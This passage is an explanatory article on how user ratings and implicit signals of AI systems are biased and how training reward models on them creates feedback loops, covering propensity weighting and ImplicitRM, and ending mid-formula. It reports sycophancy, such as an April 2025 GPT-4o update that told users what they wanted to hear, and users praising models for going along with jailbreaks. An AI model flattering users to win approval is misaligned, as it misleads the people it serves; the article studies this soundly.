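# Biases in user ratings of AI systems, and the feedback loops that follow from training on them

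## What feedback do users give an AI system, and what is it used for?

User feedback on an AI system consists of judgements, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two drafts, and traces of use, such as a copied paragraph or an irritated next message. Developers of chatbots, coding assistants and companion apps collect these signals to measure satisfaction, compare versions before release and train the next version. Huyen (2024) points out in the handbook *AI Engineering* that feedback has always guided product development, but in AI applications it also serves as training data. Errors in the feedback can therefore carry over into the system's behaviour, which then shapes the next round of feedback.

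User ratings often contain errors. They are affected by who chooses to rate, how generously those people rate, and where an answer appears on the screen. They are also affected by features such as length or flattery that please people without helping them.

### Explicit and implicit signals

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose. A thumbs button records only good or bad. A star rating adds degrees, so a user might give a correct but dull answer about the capital of France four stars out of five. In a side-by-side choice, the product shows two answers to the same question and the user picks the better one, as ChatGPT has done with drafts from two test versions of its model. Lambert goes through these interfaces in *Lecture 8* of an online course on training language models from feedback, and remarks that each shapes the preference it captures. A scale without a "tie" option,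 for example, forces users to pick a side even if they see no difference.

Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgement. Someone who asks for a definition and pastes the answer into a document presumably found it useful. But what a behaviour indicates depends on the setting. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people copy good factual answers but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, however satisfied they are. For code completion, the usual signal is the acceptance rate, the share of suggested lines that the programmer accepts with a keystroke. Pressing "regenerate" to get another draft normally counts against the first one, although some people are just curious to see a second.

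Whether a user continues a conversation is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. At Meta, whose social apps let people chat with AI characters, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, counted it as a good sign if the user wrote again within ten minutes. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found that conversations with a coding assistant inside Google lasted about ten turns when the user's messages had a negative tone, compared with six when the tone was positive and four when it was neutral. A person who chats with a character for fun probably stays because the conversation is going well, while a programmer may stay because the code still doesn't run.

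Users can also judge the answer explicitly in their next message. One developer in the Google logs wrote "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", but most complaints are milder. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts them into four types, following an earlier scheme. The user may rephrase the request, say that the answer is wrong, say that it is wrong and correct it, or ask for something missing ("Could you label y-axis in this plot?").

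First-hand figures on how often people deliberately rate AI responses are scarce. Nam and colleagues found that 372 Google developers gave a thumbs up or down on roughly 200 of about 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%, in the spring of 2025. These were regular users at a single company, and the rate may well differ for a consumer chatbot. An automatic classifier found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, mostly negative, and its labels matched those of human readers three-quarters of the time. How much implicit feedback researchers find depends heavily on how they define it. Liu and colleagues, who also count rephrasings and requests for missing detail, found feedback in more than half of users' messages in the later turns of long conversations.

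### Where a thumbs-up goes

A user who likes a chatbot's draft of a cover letter might click the thumbs-up. The most obvious use of that click is to measure user satisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, reports that 75.7% of ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, in samples of 42,857 rated interactions a month. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. If the ratings are independent of one another, 2.3 points is nearly eight times the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to luck in sampling. The study cautions that people who click are a self-selected group, so the percentage of positive ratings in any month says little about ordinary traffic. It treats trends over time as informative, but a change in who clicked, or in what they were asking for, could produce the same drop even if the answers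 got no worse.

The click can also count in an A/B test, in which the developer assigns users at random to the current version or to a candidate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tries a candidate on a small number of ChatGPT users and looks at thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of Meta's traffic for a week and expressed the result as lift:

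lift = 100 × (average under the candidate / average under the current version − 1)

If people are active 2.0 days a week with the current version and 2.1 with the candidate, the lift is 5%.

Random assignment removes much of the bias from a comparison between models. Both groups of users contain the same mix of harsh and generous raters, so a general habit of generous rating raises both averages equally. But only a small share of users click a rating, and random assignment doesn't ensure that those who do are comparable across the groups. If the candidate model annoys people so that they leave without clicking, its share of thumbs-up can rise. Randomisation also doesn't help when a candidate wins approval by flattery. OpenAI's tests looked good for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but the company began withdrawing it within days because it told users what they wanted to hear.

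Public rankings need users to compare answers side by side, because a thumbs-up on a single answer does not show whether the user would prefer another company's model. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes. Many visitors come to test the models, and Liu and colleagues describe their conversations as shorter and as having more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those in WildChat, a log of people using a free chatbot for everyday purposes. The votes still matter commercially. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, about eight months after it began selling A/B testing to companies.

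The remaining use is training, where the click can change how the next version writes cover letters for everybody.

### From clicks to a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula that scores how good a cover letter is. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers rely on preference data because people's choices can stand in for a goal that no one can specify exactly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those choices to train a model in two stages.

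In the first stage, the developer trains a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much people would approve of the answer. In the second stage, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers often add a penalty for straying too far from a reference model, such as the language model before this stage. People supply judgements only for the first stage, after which the reward model can score any number of answers that no person has read.

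To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives answer A a score *a* and answer B a score *b*, and lets the difference set the odds:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference between them matters. To rank models, one applies the formula to whole models and finds the scores that best fit the votes.

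Training a reward model works on the same principle. The developer takes pairs of answers where a person chose one over the other, and adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected), using the natural logarithm. The penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen answer one point below.

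The formula contains only the two scores, so anything that influences people's choices affects the scores. If 60% of people pick the longer of two equally correct and useful answers, the best-fitting scores put it ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The second stage then pushes the language model towards longer answers.

A thumbs-up rates one reply without comparing it to another, and developers use it slightly differently from comparisons. Nie and colleagues trained classifiers on live traffic to predict how likely a reply was, in a given conversation, to get a thumbs-up or keep the user talking. They then used these predictions to select good replies as training examples. OpenAI has also used thumbs data directly in reinforcement learning, as one of several reward signals.

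### Users and paid annotators

Developers can also hire people to judge answers. Lambert says a typical contract for this data costs around $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. The annotators follow written instructions that can run to many pages; OpenAI published a set for its InstructGPT models in 2022. Feedback from users costs far less, particularly when the developer infers it from their behaviour instead of interrupting them with questions. Users also have real needs. Someone who asks about a tax form usually has one to fill in, and will find out whether the answer worked.

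Users give feedback without guidelines, whereas Nie and colleagues could ask their annotators set questions, such as whether a reply refused a harmless request or recycled a stock phrase. They also filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis so that the reward model would not rely on either. They used the annotators' preferences as the main reward and users' signals as a supplement, because the user data stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. Users also reward the model for giving them what they want, even when that is harmful. Liu and colleagues read through Arena conversations that contained praise and found many in which the user was trying to get the model past its safety rules and praised it to encourage harmful answers.

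Lambert lists as open questions whether the preferences paid annotators express at work also hold for end users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

A model can also have more information about a user who rates its reply than about an annotator. An annotator often judges a reply from someone else's conversation, while a user judges a reply from their own. The system may have that whole conversation as input and, with a memory feature, details from earlier ones, such as the user's job, political views or worries about a relationship. Training for approval can then favour answers that suit the particular user. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

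### Noise and bias

Random error in ratings, called noise, has less effect on the average as more ratings come in. Suppose an assistant deserves 3.5 stars, but raters misclick, hurry or have different tastes, so their ratings scatter around 3.5 with a standard deviation of one star. The average of 100 ratings will typically be off by about 0.1 stars, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01.

If every rater adds half a star out of politeness, an assistant that deserves 3.5 stars will average 4.0. This consistent error is a bias, and collecting 10,000 ratings only makes the developer more confident in the wrong number. If every assistant gets the same extra half star, their ranking doesn't change. But if only one assistant gets it, because it flatters users, it can deserve 3.2, receive 3.7, and rank above an honest assistant rated 3.5.

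In an experiment at Meta, noise from disagreement among annotators did no visible harm to reward models, at least for a quality as subjective as how engaging a reply is. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies. A reward model trained only on pairs where all three agreed picked the winner in 70.9% of unanimous test pairs. One trained on every pair, with one annotator's label drawn at random, picked it in 71.0%, and the untrained baseline did so in 66.8%. However, the test would miss a bias that all three annotators shared, such as a liking for exclamation marks, because their labels would still agree.

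### Where bias gets in

Bias can enter before anyone rates anything, because people judge only the answers the product shows them, in the layout it uses. It can also come from differences in who responds. Microsoft, in its guidance for designers of AI products, warns that users with moderate views may leave no feedback at all. Raters also bring their own biases, such as politeness or a taste for confident prose. And a system may learn something broader than the raters meant. If users' clicks reward agreement in conversations about essays, for example, agreement can also score higher in conversations about medication.

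In the tenth chapter of *AI Engineering*, Huyen describes four biases in user feedback: leniency bias, randomness, position bias and preference bias. She treats degenerate feedback loops as a separate danger. Leniency bias is rating an answer higher than it deserves, perhaps by half a star, and preference bias is favoring an answer for features such as its length. Randomness mostly adds noise. If a fifth of voters choose between two answers at random, a model that careful readers prefer 70% of the time still wins 66% of the votes. Position bias can favor one model consistently. If that fifth always choose the answer on the left, and the product always puts the new model there, the new model wins 60% of the votes even when the two models are equally good. This becomes a degenerate feedback loop if the developer takes the 60% as proof of quality, trains on it, and puts the winner on the left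 again.

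## Who leaves feedback, and what does silence mean?

Most messages to a chatbot express no opinion of its last answer. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Feedback suffers from selection bias if the answers that receive it differ from the rest, or if the people who give it differ from those who stay silent.

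The direction of the bias depends on the type of feedback. Thumbs ratings can be mostly positive, and about three-quarters of those for Claude were in late 2024. Written reactions are mostly complaints. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) examined the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from Chatbot Arena. They removed non-English and offensive conversations, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total, nine of them positive. Their explanation is that a correction may get the user a better answer, while a thank-you has less practical use. A developer who looked only at written reactions would think nearly everyone was unhappy, even if most users got what they wanted and left.

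### What a missing copy can mean

Wang and colleagues describe the problem with a short formula. Taking copying as the signal, they write

Y = Y* × T

The developer sees only Y, which is 1 if the user copies the answer and 0 otherwise. Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied. T is 1 if the user is ready to act, meaning they would copy a satisfying answer in this situation.

A copy requires both satisfaction and readiness to act, so under this model every copied answer satisfied someone. A missing copy has three possible explanations:

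- The user was satisfied but passive, like someone who enjoyed a chat about films and had no reason to paste it anywhere.
- The user was dissatisfied and active, like someone who needed a definition for an essay and didn't want this one.
- The user was dissatisfied and passive, like someone who found the film chat dull and wouldn't have copied a good one either.

If the developer counts every uncopied answer as a failure, satisfied users who don't copy the answer are counted as dissatisfied. This does the most damage when some kinds of answer are much less likely to be copied than others. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 factual answers and 1,000 chat answers. The factual answers satisfy 70% of users, and 40% of those satisfied users copy them. The chat answers satisfy 90%, but only 5% of those satisfied users copy them.

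| | Factual answers | Chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 900 |
| Share of satisfied users who copy | 40% | 5% |
| Copies | 280 | 45 |
| Weight of each copy | 1/0.40 = 2.5 | 1/0.05 = 20 |
| Weighted copies | 700 | 900 |

The chat answers satisfy more people, but their raw copy rate is 4.5%, compared with 28% for the factual answers. Judged by that rate alone, the factual answers look six times as good. A reward model trained on the raw copies would learn to give higher scores to answers that look like encyclopedia entries.

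### Inverse propensity weighting

The last two rows of the table correct the mistake. If 40% of satisfied users copy a factual answer, each copy stands for 2.5 satisfied users. If 5% copy a chat answer, each copy stands for 20.

An answer's propensity, *p*, is the chance that a satisfied user copies it. If a share *s* of users is satisfied, the copy rate is *s* × *p*, and dividing by *p* gives *s*. When propensities differ between answers, the developer can use inverse propensity weighting. Each copy is counted 1/*p* times, using that answer's own *p*, and the total is divided by the number of all answers, copied or not. On average each answer contributes *s* × *p* × 1/*p* = *s*, so the differences in propensity cancel out. The method fails if *p* is zero, because satisfied users then never copy the answer and there are no copies to weight.

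The method comes from statistics, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) traces it to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied it to systems that recommend films and songs. These systems have a similar problem, because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so a horror fan's hatred of romances hardly appears in the data. The paper compares a recommendation to a drug, since doctors see how a patient does on the drug they prescribed but not how the same patient would have done on another.

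They tested the idea on film ratings, filling in the missing ones so that every rating had a known "true" value. They then revealed about 5% of the ratings, with high ratings more likely to appear, and used these to judge some deliberately flawed predictors. One predictor mistook some one-star films for five-star films and had a true average error of 0.102 stars. Another made the milder mistake of rating some four-star films as five-star, and had a true average error of 0.026. When measured on the revealed ratings without weighting, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked better. Weighting brought the average estimates back to 0.102 and 0.026.

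Schnabel and colleagues set the propensities themselves in that test, but with real users a developer has to estimate them. A small random sample helps a great deal. In a Yahoo dataset, 15,400 users gave more than 300,000 ratings to songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of them also rated ten songs picked at random. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings to estimate how much more likely people were to rate songs they loved. A model trained with the resulting weights had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the remaining random ratings, compared with 1.89 for the same kind of model without weights. For a dataset of coat ratings, they estimated propensities without a random sample, using details such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09.

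Clicks and copies are harder to correct than star ratings. A one-star rating shows that the user disliked the song, whereas a missing click could mean that the user didn't want the song or never saw it. In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019) modelled the probability of a click as exposure (the probability that the user sees the item) times relevance (the probability that the user wants it). The logs record neither, so Saito and colleagues estimated exposure from popularity, assuming that more people had seen the items with many clicks. On the Yahoo songs, this improved one measure of the top five recommendations by 20% over an earlier method. But a song can also be popular because it is good, and then the method underestimates its relevance.

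### The price of large weights

If the assumed propensities are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. In the example, 5% of satisfied users copy chat answers. If the developer believes the figure is 10%, each copy gets a weight of 10 and estimated satisfaction comes out at 45% instead of 90%. If the developer believes it is 4%, the estimate is 112.5%, which the developer can at least recognize as impossible.

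Even correct propensities are expensive when they are small. A handful of extra copies by chance counts for little at a weight of 2.5 and for a lot at a weight of 20. For a simple satisfaction rate over *n* independent answers, the variance formula that Saito and colleagues derive reduces to

variance = *s*(1/*p* − *s*)/*n*

With 1,000 answers of each kind, the typical error due to chance is 3.5 percentage points for factual answers and 13 for chat answers. Asking all 1,000 chat users whether they were satisfied would reduce the chat error to about one point. With copies alone, the developer would need almost 14 times as many chat answers to measure them as precisely as the factual ones.

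One remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum propensity, or floor, so that no weight grows too large. With a floor of 0.10, the chat weight falls from 20 to 10 and the typical error halves. But the estimate also halves, to 45%, and the chat answers again rank below the factual ones. Clipping works better when only a few answers have very small propensities, since the floor then affects little of the data. Saito and colleagues tried floors between 0.01 and 0.10 and kept the one that performed best on held-out data.

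Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with predictions. Dudík and colleagues explain it with a survey that some people don't answer. The statistician could weight the replies by how likely people of that age, sex and income are to respond, or could predict everyone's opinion from the same details. A doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions and, where a reply exists, adds the difference between the reply and the prediction, multiplied by 1/*p*. Its bias depends on the product of the errors in the predictions and the propensities. If the predictions are 10 points too high and the true propensities are 20% lower than assumed, the estimate is 2 points too high. If either the predictions or the propensities are right, the estimate has no bias.

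This method needs replies that can be either favourable or unfavourable. When a user copies an answer, that is always a favourable reply, so a developer applying the method to copy data has to invent the unfavourable ones, usually by counting uncopied answers as bad.

### Estimating satisfaction and propensity together

Wang and colleagues designed their method, ImplicitRM, for data in which the developer sees only the copies. A language model first turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. One small neural network uses this list to predict *s*, the chance that the user is satisfied, and another uses it to predict *t*, the chance that the user is ready to act. Training alternates between two steps.

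The first step works out how likely each answer is to belong to each group. Copied answers are easy, because the user must have been satisfied and active. For an uncopied answer, the probabilities are:

- satisfied but passive: *s*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *st*)
- dissatisfied and active: (1 − *s*)*t*/(1 − *st*)
- dissatisfied and passive: (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*)/(1 − *st*)

The denominator is the chance that the user doesn't copy the answer. If nobody copied the chat answer from the example, with *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.05, the chance that the user was satisfied is still about 90%. For an uncopied factual answer, with *s* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.4, it is 58%. Silence after a factual answer is stronger evidence that the user was dissatisfied, because satisfied users copy factual answers more often.

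The second step adjusts the networks to fit these probabilities. The satisfaction network's target is 100% for a copied answer and 90% for the uncopied chat answer. The other network's targets are the probabilities that the user was ready to act. The new predictions give new group probabilities, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the developer keeps the satisfaction network as the reward model.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective for this network is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, which is a large assumption. A copy rate of 4.5% fits 90% satisfaction and 5% readiness to act, but it fits 50% and 9% equally well. If the networks start from 50% and 9%, the first step estimates a 48% chance that an uncopied answer satisfied the user. Averaging the uncopied answers with the copied ones gives exactly 50%, so the second step leaves the prediction unchanged. Patterns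 across many kinds of answer may narrow the possibilities, but the copies alone can't confirm that the networks have found the right combination.

In the experiments, ImplicitRM predicted the true labels better than 15 alternatives did. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those labels that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

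| Dataset | Uncopied counted as bad | Inverse propensity weighting | Best alternative | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harm) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting did poorly because it still counted uncopied answers as bad. ImplicitRM had a modest lead over the strongest alternatives, which allow for good answers among the unlabelled ones. On another measure, average absolute error, one of these alternatives beat ImplicitRM on two of the three datasets. Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a small Qwen model to refuse harmful requests. When trained with ImplicitRM, it gave safe responses to 92.6% of the prompts in a standard test, compared with 90.6% with the best alternative and 83.8% with the model that counted uncopied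 answers as bad.

However, these experiments did not use real copying. Wang and colleagues took datasets with explicit labels, split the labels into good and bad, and hid some of the good ones to imitate silence. They made the chance of acting depend on the true label, although their derivation assumes that acting and satisfaction are independent for a given prompt and answer. They also chose at random which good labels to hide so, as they describe it, a good factual answer was no more likely to keep its "copy" than a good piece of conversation. The experiments therefore show that the method can find good answers among unlabelled ones, but they hardly test the problem in the example, where people copy facts but not chat. To test that, researchers would need to record copying in a real product and also ask some of the silent users whether they were satisfied.

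### Can a model learn from what users write?

Written reactions avoid part of this problem, since a complaint is clearly negative. Don-Yehiya and colleagues concluded that such reactions make useful training data. They used a language model to search LMSYS-Chat-1M for feedback, and it found about 174,000 examples, with some 15 negative ones for every positive one. Only 58 of the model's 134 finds were correct in the conversations the researchers had labelled by hand. They then trained three models on about 8,400 answers that had apparently received praise. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons.

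The original models were a weak baseline, though, because they had been trained only to continue text, not to hold a conversation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen chat answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, this version beat the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. With two other automatic judges, the gap was four and six points. Most of the improvement came from training on any chat answers, and choosing praised ones added a little.

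Liu and colleagues had more doubts about praise. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, and found that positive feedback was rare. They then used a language model to find more examples and compared the requests that led to praise with randomly chosen ones. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both logs, which fits their observation that some users praise a model for going along with a jailbreak, an attempt to get around its safety rules. These requests were also less clear and less demanding than average in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but slightly better than average in WildChat.

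The automatic search makes these comparisons uncertain. When Liu and colleagues tested it on their hand-labelled conversations, only about a quarter of the messages it marked as praise really were praise. If the mistakes were unrelated to toxicity, they would shrink any real difference, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

They also tried training on the feedback using KTO, a method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. The result depended on the starting model. Mistral-7B, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also used, improved from 3.1 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, to 3.9 with feedback from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 5.1 with feedback from WildChat. Vicuna-7B, which could already chat, stayed at about 6.1. On the longer and harder tasks of WildBench, Vicuna fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on which log the feedback came from.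 The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Raw feedback helped a model that still had to learn how to answer, but it didn't improve one that could already chat and sometimes made it worse.

A complaint also contains information about what went wrong. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the criticised answers, either from the original request alone or with the complaint as a guide. Training on the guided rewrites gave better results on MT-Bench in three of four comparisons, but worse results on WildBench in all four. One possible reason is that WildBench requests already state in detail what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely.

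Peng and colleagues got better results by cleaning the feedback first. They sorted users' messages into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction, and discarded most of the neutral ones. Because praise was scarce, they counted an engaged follow-up question as mildly positive. This assumption is risky for coding, where a long conversation can be a sign of trouble. The reward model trained on the remaining 186,000 examples did better than conventional ones on a test designed to catch a preference for style over accuracy, but worse than most of them on another widely used test. When they used it to train a Llama model that could already chat, the Llama model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with a conventional reward model raised the score to 60.4.

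Peng and colleagues also found that, among datasets of equal size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models. A small group of frequent complainers is therefore a poor substitute for a broad sample, even if they write as many messages.

Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 cases, about 0.3% of their data, in which users had complained when the chatbot correctly refused a harmful request. This had the largest effect of all their cleaning steps. Without it, the smaller version of their reward model preferred the proper refusal in only 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with it. Users who accepted a refusal had little reason to write anything, so nearly all the feedback on refusals came from people who wanted the harmful answer.

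## Why do people rate more kindly than their experience warrants?

Leniency bias is the tendency to give more stars than one's experience warrants. It would raise the average even if every user rated every answer. Users may rate generously out of politeness, to avoid harming anyone, or to skip the form that follows a low score. Criticizing can also be harder when ratings are public, and on some scales five stars has come to mean only that nothing went wrong.

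A high average rating may reflect real satisfaction rather than leniency. To distinguish the two, researchers compare ratings with a second measure of the same experience, such as a private answer alongside a public one. Alternatively, they vary something unrelated to quality and check whether the ratings change.

### Politeness towards a computer

People tend to describe a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks about it than when someone else does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether this also happens when the teacher is a computer. The computer presented facts about American culture, set a test and then praised its own teaching. Participants judged the session by 21 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "fair". Ten people answered on the same computer, ten on an identical computer elsewhere and ten on paper. Those who answered on the same computer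 were the most positive, and a second study with 30 people and a talking computer had the same result.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text-based version with 132 people. In the original, an index of positivity averaged 5.6 when people rated a computer on that same computer and 4.5 when they rated it on another. In the repeat, both groups averaged 5.7. The new sample was large enough to detect an effect close to the original in size, but could have missed an effect of up to about a third of a standard deviation. Heyselaar suspects that people stopped being polite to computers once they were no longer a novelty. But participants may also have assumed that the two machines shared data, and so been polite on both.

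Other attempts have given mixed results. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), in *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?*, didn't find the effect with robots. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports no effect among adults aged 18 to 29, but finds that people aged 43 to 51 still respond to computers socially. Heyselaar's participants were 23 on average, which is within the younger group's age range.

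The computer in these experiments called itself "this computer" and never "I". A chatbot that jokes and apologises might bring out more courtesy, but chat logs contain little of it. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of 250,000 conversations and polite in 5.6%, where a "please" or "thank you" can count as polite. This evidence is indirect, because someone who types bare commands may still rate the chatbot kindly.

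Courtesy may also depend on how human the system looks. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,684 people became less polite over a session, and did so faster with an AI than with a person. A human-like avatar slowed the decline.

### Harm and publicity

A freelancer can lose work over a bad rating, which gives clients a reason to rate kindly. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) studied a large online labour market where employers rate the people they hire for jobs such as programming or data entry. The share of jobs with a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and ratings also rose in four other marketplaces.

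Better freelancers could explain the high public ratings, so Filippas and colleagues compared those ratings with employers' private answers. Starting in April 2013, the platform asked employers whether they would hire the person again, and promised not to show the answer to the freelancer or to other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Among those who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28.4% still gave at least four stars, whereas very few employers gave a favorable private answer and a low public rating.

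The two questions were worded differently, which could explain part of this gap. In June 2014, the platform replaced the private question with a score from 0 to 10. Over the following months, the private scores fell while the public scores for the same jobs rose slightly, which is harder to attribute to wording.

For the longer period, Filippas and colleagues used the comments that employers wrote alongside their star ratings. They trained a model on early comments to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. The comments became more favourable, but the stars rose much faster. More than half of the increase in stars over six years came from lower standards. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, according to a later version of the paper.

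Employers might rate kindly because they fear an angry freelancer or because they are reluctant to damage someone's prospects. After ten months of collecting private scores, the platform began to publish each freelancer's average, in batches that hid who had given which score. Retaliation was still difficult, but a low score could now lose the freelancer work. Scores began to rise at once, while the tone of written comments hardly changed. This suggests that employers were reluctant to do harm, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes at the time caused the rise.

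### How five stars came to mean "nothing went wrong"

This kind of inflation reinforces itself. A three-star rating does little harm when many freelancers average three stars, but it makes a freelancer look incompetent once nearly everyone has five, so employers become more reluctant to give it.

Uber's rules for drivers have a similar effect. Business Insider's *Uber's internal charts show how its driver-rating system actually works* describes a 2014 guide that told San Francisco drivers their accounts were at risk if their average was 4.6 or lower. Only 2–3% of drivers were below that line, and only 5% of trips received three stars or fewer. Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023) gives a minimum average of 4.5 over a driver's last 500 ratings in Minneapolis and St Paul, "the lowest threshold in the country". Four stars sounds like a good mark, but a driver who received four stars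 from every passenger would face suspension and eventually removal.

According to Business Insider's *A lawsuit forced Uber to explain why it deactivates drivers*, Uber sets the minimum acceptable driver rating based on each city's average. If passengers rate more generously, that minimum can rise, and a four-star rating then harms a driver more than before.

A low rating can also take the passenger longer to give. Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes a plan to make riders explain any rating below five. A rider who thought the trip deserved four could skip the explanation by pressing five. Quartz gives no figure for how many riders do this. A chatbot that opens a comment box only after a thumbs-down creates the same incentive.

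### Do people go easy on chatbots?

Nobody loses a job when a chatbot gets a thumbs-down, and other users usually never see it. The motives for kind ratings that have the best evidence in the labour market should therefore be weak here. Users may still carry over habits from other apps, such as giving five stars when nothing went wrong.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 test this. A direct test would ask half of a chatbot's users for a rating inside the chat and the other half on a neutral page, as Nass and colleagues did with computers. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, comparing two measures of the same conversation. Paid participants chatted for 10 to 15 minutes with one of six models, without being told which. A second chatbot then interviewed them and asked for a rating from one to five. The researchers kept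 1,206 sessions after discarding those of poor quality.

The average star rating was 4.58, about nine-tenths of the way up its scale. A language model also scored the participants' spoken-style answers as 1 (bad), 2 (mediocre) or 3 (good), and their general impressions averaged 1.97, about halfway up that scale. Llama 3.3 had the highest star rating of the six models but the second-lowest general impression, and DeepSeek-V3 had the second-lowest star rating but the best general impression.

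Liu, Wang and colleagues take the difference as a sign of leniency, but it may also depend on the question asked. When the interviewer asked whether the chatbot had understood the request, participants' answers averaged 2.60, four-fifths of the way up the scale. A participant who calls the chatbot's answers helpful but wordy may sound lukewarm in an interview and still sincerely think they deserve five stars. The participants were also doing paid work, and may have hesitated to criticise what looked like the client's product. The study makes leniency towards chatbots plausible but doesn't establish its size.

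### Why the same users complain in the chat

Written feedback in chat logs is mostly negative, which seems to contradict the idea that people are lenient, but considering what the user gains from giving feedback can reconcile the two. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on research in organisations, where people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, time and social drawbacks. It cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which 3.89% contained feedback, often as terse as "wrong".

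Complaining during a conversation may get the user a better answer, but a low rating at the end gets them nothing and may open a form. Someone could write "wrong", receive a corrected answer and leave five stars. That rating may be fair, since it covers the whole conversation and not just the reply they complained about. According to *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), users who thanked the chatbot also typically did so in their last message.

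The logs are therefore good evidence against the idea that people are generally polite to chatbots, but weak evidence against lenient star ratings. The users who complain may also not be the ones who leave ratings. A developer would have to compare the same users' messages and ratings to settle the question.

### When leniency changes the ranking

If every rating rises by the same amount, the ranking of assistants doesn't change. But when ratings have a ceiling, uniform leniency makes assistants harder to tell apart. For example, if all raters add one star but can't give more than five, experiences that warrant four and five stars both get five.

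| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves 3, 4 and 5 stars | 40%, 40%, 20% | 20%, 40%, 40% | |
| Mean deserved | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Receives 4 and 5 stars | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | |
| Mean received | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

B is still ahead, but the gap has halved because the answers that deserved five stars couldn't gain anything. On its own, halving the gap would make it necessary to collect four times as many ratings. The ratings are also less spread out, however, which makes a small gap easier to see. The number required is proportional to

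(variance of A + variance of B) / gap²

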